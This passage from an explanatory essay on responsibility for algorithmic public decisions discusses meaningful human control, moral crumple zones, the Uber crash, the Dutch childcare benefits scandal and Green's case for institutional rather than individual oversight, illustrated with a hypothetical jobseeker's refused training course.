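| Culpability | Someone whom others can fairly blame | The supplier, the office and the adviser each have a good excuse | Give someone both knowledge of the system's limits and the duty to act on it |
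| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain the decision to the person affected | The adviser can't tell Marta why her score is 22 | Train advisers and give them explanations they can use |
| Public accountability | An official who can explain the system to the public | Only the supplier understands the model, and it won't disclose how it works | Keep that knowledge inside the office and require officials to answer questions |
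| Active responsibility | People who see preventing harm as their job | The engineers leave fairness to the office, and the office leaves it to the engineers | Build professional norms and incentives for prevention |

A remedy for one gap can leave the others open. An insurance scheme could pay Marta without anyone having to prove fault, but nobody would have to explain her refusal or prevent the next one. Software that explains its scores would help her adviser answer her questions, but it might not show that the entry about her mother was old.

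Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also have a good reply to Matthias. A manager who deploys a system knowing that nobody can predict its behaviour may be to blame for that choice, even if nobody can explain what the system later does.

The philosophers Simpson and Müller think that society can accept some gaps in blame. Bridges occasionally collapse even though the engineers took every reasonable precaution, and people accept that nobody is to blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, who discuss their work, agree that some gaps are acceptable, but object that nobody has settled what counts as a reasonable precaution for AI, and they don't want engineers to settle it alone. Their objection is strong for new kinds of system but weaker for an employment office that scores jobseekers, because outdated records and hurried reviewers are familiar problems, and an office that ignores them can hardly claim to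 have taken reasonable care.

### Meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci recommend designing systems for "meaningful human control", an idea from the debate about autonomous weapons. They use the 2018 definition by Santoni de Sio and the philosopher Jeroen van den Hoven, which sets two conditions for the whole arrangement of software, people and rules.

*Tracking* means that the arrangement responds to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, and to the relevant facts. One test is to change a fact and see whether the decision changes when it should. For example, if Marta's mother moves into a nursing home, her care no longer limits the jobs Marta can take. Tracking is poor if the refusal stands unless the adviser happens to ask. A person can notice the change instead of the software, so an adviser with time to talk can improve control over the arrangement without altering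 the model.

*Tracing* requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can and cannot do, and recognises that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. That person must also be able to act on this. Suppose an engineer at the supplier knows that entries about care duties go out of date, but thinks the office is responsible for how they are used. The adviser accepts responsibility for the decisions but thinks the entries are current. The condition fails because neither person has both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility, though a phone call between them might be enough to fix this.

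A manager or an engineer can satisfy the tracing condition, whereas the conditions for effective oversight concern the reviewer. An arrangement could therefore be under meaningful human control even if the reviewer has almost no power. This helps assign responsibility because it directs attention to people whose names aren't on the letter.

The definition doesn't specify whose reasons are relevant. Poland's profiling tool responded well to the labour ministry's secret quotas but badly to parliament's instruction to consider each jobseeker's needs. Whether it passes the tracking test depends on the political question of which should have prevailed.

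### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied high-profile accidents with automated systems and the media coverage that followed. Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which people wrongly attribute responsibility to someone who had little control over the system. EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography, explains that while a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, a moral crumple zone protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator.

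The term therefore applies only to people who had little control and were blamed anyway. It doesn't cover operators who could have prevented the harm, or powerless reviewers who escape blame.

### The Uber crash

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Its operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary.

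Chiodo and colleagues reconstruct the last seconds from the report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator. The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes. It detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its designers had not programmed it to recognise pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. For about four seconds it classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and "other". It warned Vasquez only 0.2 seconds before the impact, roughly a person's reaction time. Vasquez had been looking down for about six seconds, allegedly at a phone, and took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg.

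The warning came too late to help, but Vasquez's job was to watch the road whether or not a warning came. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Vasquez therefore had real control, so this is not a pure case of a moral crumple zone.

Uber had more control, however. It had asked Vasquez to stay alert for long periods with nothing to do, which people are known to be bad at. Some months before the crash, it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. It had also turned off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own system was driving. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also assign some responsibility to Arizona's authorities, because they had allowed the tests in order to attract technology companies.

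Only Vasquez faced criminal charges. A prosecutor decided in 2019 that there was no basis for charging Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

Chiodo and colleagues go further and say that Vasquez bore the civil liability too, while Uber was "absolved of all legal liability". This is misleading, because Uber reached a confidential settlement with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks of her death. The settlement doesn't establish that Uber was liable, but no court cleared it of civil liability either. The idea of a moral crumple zone therefore fits the criminal case much better than the civil one.

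### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a model trained on past cases to score the risk of errors and fraud in applications for childcare benefit. One factor in the score was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Officials reviewed the highest-scoring applications, but Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that nobody told them why an application had scored highly. The tax authority also made many parents repay their entire benefit because of small mistakes in their paperwork, which left some of them tens of thousands of euros in debt.

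The reviewers could examine an application, but could not judge whether the software had flagged it for a good reason. If a score was high partly because the applicant was a foreigner, the reviewer saw only the high score and might then read an ordinary mistake as a sign of fraud. A reviewer could still be at fault for treating a parent harshly, but not for failing to notice how the score used nationality.

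Yet institutions were blamed more than the reviewers. A parliamentary inquiry in December 2020 criticised the government, the tax authority, parliament and the courts. The cabinet resigned the following month, and the data protection authority later fined the tax authority 2.75 million euros. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci use an older term, "the problem of many hands", for harm to which many people contribute. It describes the scandal better than "moral crumple zone" does, because parliament passed strict rules, officials applied them harshly, and for years the courts upheld the results. The algorithm helped select families for this treatment, but many became victims through other fraud investigations, so a better-informed reviewer would not have prevented the whole scandal.

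### How people divide blame

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad and colleagues asked people to judge crashes in cars that a human and a machine controlled together. Participants put more blame on whichever one had made a mistake, but when both had, they blamed the machine less. This supports Elish's suspicion that having a human operator can protect the technology from criticism.

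Overriding software can also be riskier for a reviewer than agreeing with it. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked American adults to imagine being jurors in a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed a patient's brain bleed. When the radiologist had not used AI, about 56 per cent sided with the patient. When an AI system had detected the bleed and the radiologist had disagreed with it, the share rose to about 73 per cent. When the AI had also missed the bleed, the share was 50 per cent, but the difference from 56 could easily be chance.

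Doctors have a reason to defer to the software even when it seems wrong. If they override it and are mistaken, the patient's lawyer can use the override as evidence against them, and they get little credit for overriding it correctly.

Both experiments used short descriptions of imaginary cases, and a real jury would hear much more. The jurors also judged only the radiologist, so the result doesn't show how much they would have blamed the hospital that bought the system. The evidence on blame comes mostly from cars and medicine and may not apply to refusing someone a training course, where nobody can be sure the refusal did any harm.

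### Does more involvement make responsibility harder to assign?

Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction, in which the software asks a person several questions before reaching a result. But they claim that it makes responsibility harder to assign, and that this trade-off is "unavoidable". It is easy to say what Marta's adviser did if the adviser only signs at the end, but after twenty questions and answers between the adviser and the software, it may be hard to say which of them caused the refusal.

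Their argument starts from computability theory. Every question creates a point where the computation can branch, so more questions make the result harder to predict. They then state, without proof, that predicting what will happen is the same as explaining what has happened. This is wrong in general. A football match is hard to predict, but anyone with a recording can explain how the winning goal came about.

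Their own definitions also count against the claim. They model the software as a deterministic machine, which always produces the same result from the same file and answers. If the office has saved the file, the software version and the adviser's answers, it can replay Marta's case exactly, however many branches the computation might have taken.

A real difficulty remains, which an invented exchange illustrates:

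1. The software asks whether Marta still cares for her mother. The adviser wrongly answers yes.
2. It asks for how many hours a week. The adviser enters 20, and the software gives Marta a score of 22.
3. After her complaint, the office runs the case again and answers no to the first question. The software now asks something new, namely whether Marta could work full time.

Nobody answered that question at the time. The office can try both answers and may find that "yes" gives a score of 31 and "no" gives 26. With a threshold of 30, Marta lost her course because of the adviser's mistake only if she could have worked full time. The record doesn't show whether she could, though Marta probably knows. If ten more yes-or-no questions followed the mistake, there could be 1,024 combinations of answers, and nobody could reconstruct every answer. The software's questions may also have changed how the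 adviser thought about the case.

Long exchanges can therefore make responsibility harder to assign in practice, but good records reduce the problem, and the mathematics doesn't show that it is unavoidable. The paper is also inconsistent about the trade-off, because it says that more explainability means less responsibility, and vice versa, but then argues that long exchanges damage both. In return, the office gains the reviewer's influence, which makes this a version of the dilemma that Tschiatschek and colleagues described.

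A single signature at the end makes it easy to assign responsibility for a decision, but this has little value if it picks the wrong person. The signer may have had no way of knowing about the mistake.

Chiodo and colleagues don't want reviewers to carry the liability alone, and suggest that courts could borrow from asbestos cases. A single exposure can cause mesothelioma, a deadly cancer, and a worker with several employers often can't prove which one caused it. In 2006 Britain's highest court made each employer pay in proportion to the exposure it was responsible for, even though that employer might not have caused the illness.

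Parliament changed this rule for mesothelioma within months. A victim can now claim the full amount from any responsible employer, who can then seek contributions from the others. The new rule would suit someone in Marta's position better, because she could claim the full amount from the office and leave it to seek a contribution from its supplier. The office and the supplier would still find it difficult to divide the cost, because they have no measure comparable to years of exposure.

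### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Green found two flaws in the 41 oversight policies. The evidence suggests that people can't reliably perform the oversight the policies require, and the policies make bad algorithms look acceptable because a person is supposedly checking them.

Green thinks even policies requiring "meaningful" oversight have the first flaw. These policies generally call for reviewers to be able to override the software, to understand it, and to consider all the relevant information. But many judges can already override risk scores and often do so badly. Explanations can make people trust wrong advice more. Automation bias persists even when people receive training and explicit instructions to check the system.

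The second flaw would remain even if reviewers were excellent. Green points out that an agency can promote its algorithm as better than human judgement, then tell critics that a human makes the decision. The Austrian employment service promoted its model as objective and precise, but called it only a "second opinion" when people raised concerns.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court similarly relied on human discretion in *State v. Loomis* (2016). It allowed judges to consider risk scores in sentencing as long as the scores did not determine the sentence. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green calls this circular, because a score is useless if it is not allowed to change any sentence and raises the court's original concerns if it does. This argument is a little too simple, since evidence can influence a decision without determining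 it. But the court gave judges no practical way to tell when a score had influenced them too much.

In Detroit, police arrested a Black man, Robert Williams, after facial recognition software wrongly matched him to a suspect. The companies behind the software blamed the police investigation. So did the police chief, who called it "sloppy" and said that the detective and the commanding officer had been disciplined. Yet the chief had admitted that the software was wrong 96 per cent of the time. At that rate, a detective would have to reject 24 of every 25 matches. Green accepts that the officers should have been more careful, but holds the chief more responsible for choosing to use such a system, and the companies for supplying it. In 2024 the city settled with Williams for 300,000 dollars and agreed that police would no longer arrest anyone based on a match alone.

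### Institutional oversight

Green would replace reliance on individual reviewers with "institutional oversight". Before using an algorithm in important decisions, an agency would have to justify doing so in writing. Green would ban some uses outright, including facial recognition by the police. For the rest, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. Trustworthiness depends on rigorous testing, openness and the stakes.

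| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit | People decide without the algorithm |
| More trustworthy algorithm | The algorithm makes most or all of the decision | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit |

Marta's office belongs in the right-hand column, because advisers have to weigh circumstances that no form covers. The office would therefore have to show that its advisers decide better with the score, even if the algorithm is good. Green suggests starting with cheap laboratory tests on ordinary people and then testing the staff who would use the system. The agency would keep monitoring after the launch, for example by checking overrides for racial differences.

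The public or an elected body would then have to approve the agency's report. Green's model for cities is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where departments need the city council's approval before they use surveillance technology. State and federal agencies could publish their plans, invite comments and respond to them, as they do for new regulations.

Under this procedure, people would ask why the agency had adopted the system before asking why a reviewer had missed a mistake. Green doesn't exempt reviewers from all blame when something goes wrong, but thinks an agency should not blame them for failing at a task it never showed they could do.

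### Objections and the question of appeals

Some newer evidence about reviewers is more favorable than Green's survey. In the Colorado child protection trial, staff and software seem to have corrected each other's biases. The trial weakens the case for Green's general pessimism, but it supports the proposal because it is the kind of test Green wants agencies to run.

A more serious problem is that public approval could become another formality. The agency that wants the algorithm would write the report, and a council with forty other items on its agenda might trust it. Oversight by councillors would then give the public the same false sense of security that Green criticises in oversight by human reviewers. Independent testing would help, as would making approval expire after two years unless the agency publishes results from real use.

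Critics of Green's view might also reply that without reviewers, people would have nobody to appeal to. Green rejects simply removing human oversight, but the proposal would let an algorithm decide almost alone when it is trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion. Michigan's false fraud findings show the danger of misjudging when those conditions are met, because whether someone has claimed money fraudulently might seem a plain question of fact.

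Green is also sceptical of appeals. They put the burden on people the decision has already harmed, many of whom lack the means or knowledge to appeal, and a correction can come too late. The low appeal rate alleged in the UnitedHealth case suggests this burden is a serious problem. Green also expects the people who hear appeals to override algorithms badly.

That last point is less convincing. Reviewers tend to do better when they have relevant information that the software lacks, and an appeal is a good way to get it because the person affected knows what is missing from the file. Marta could explain in one sentence that her mother has moved. An appeal can't replace a careful first decision, but unlike a score of 22, it gives the reviewer something specific to check.

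Someone other than the adviser who signed the refusal should hear the appeal, and that person needs the authority to reverse the refusal. Someone must also be able to act on what several appeals have in common. The FedScoop opinion piece *Just having a 'human in the loop' is not AI governance* argues that an institution needs officials who have the power to suspend a system and must accept responsibility when it fails. If ten carers win their appeals because of outdated entries, such an official could stop the software from using entries of that kind until staff have checked them, including those for carers who never appealed.
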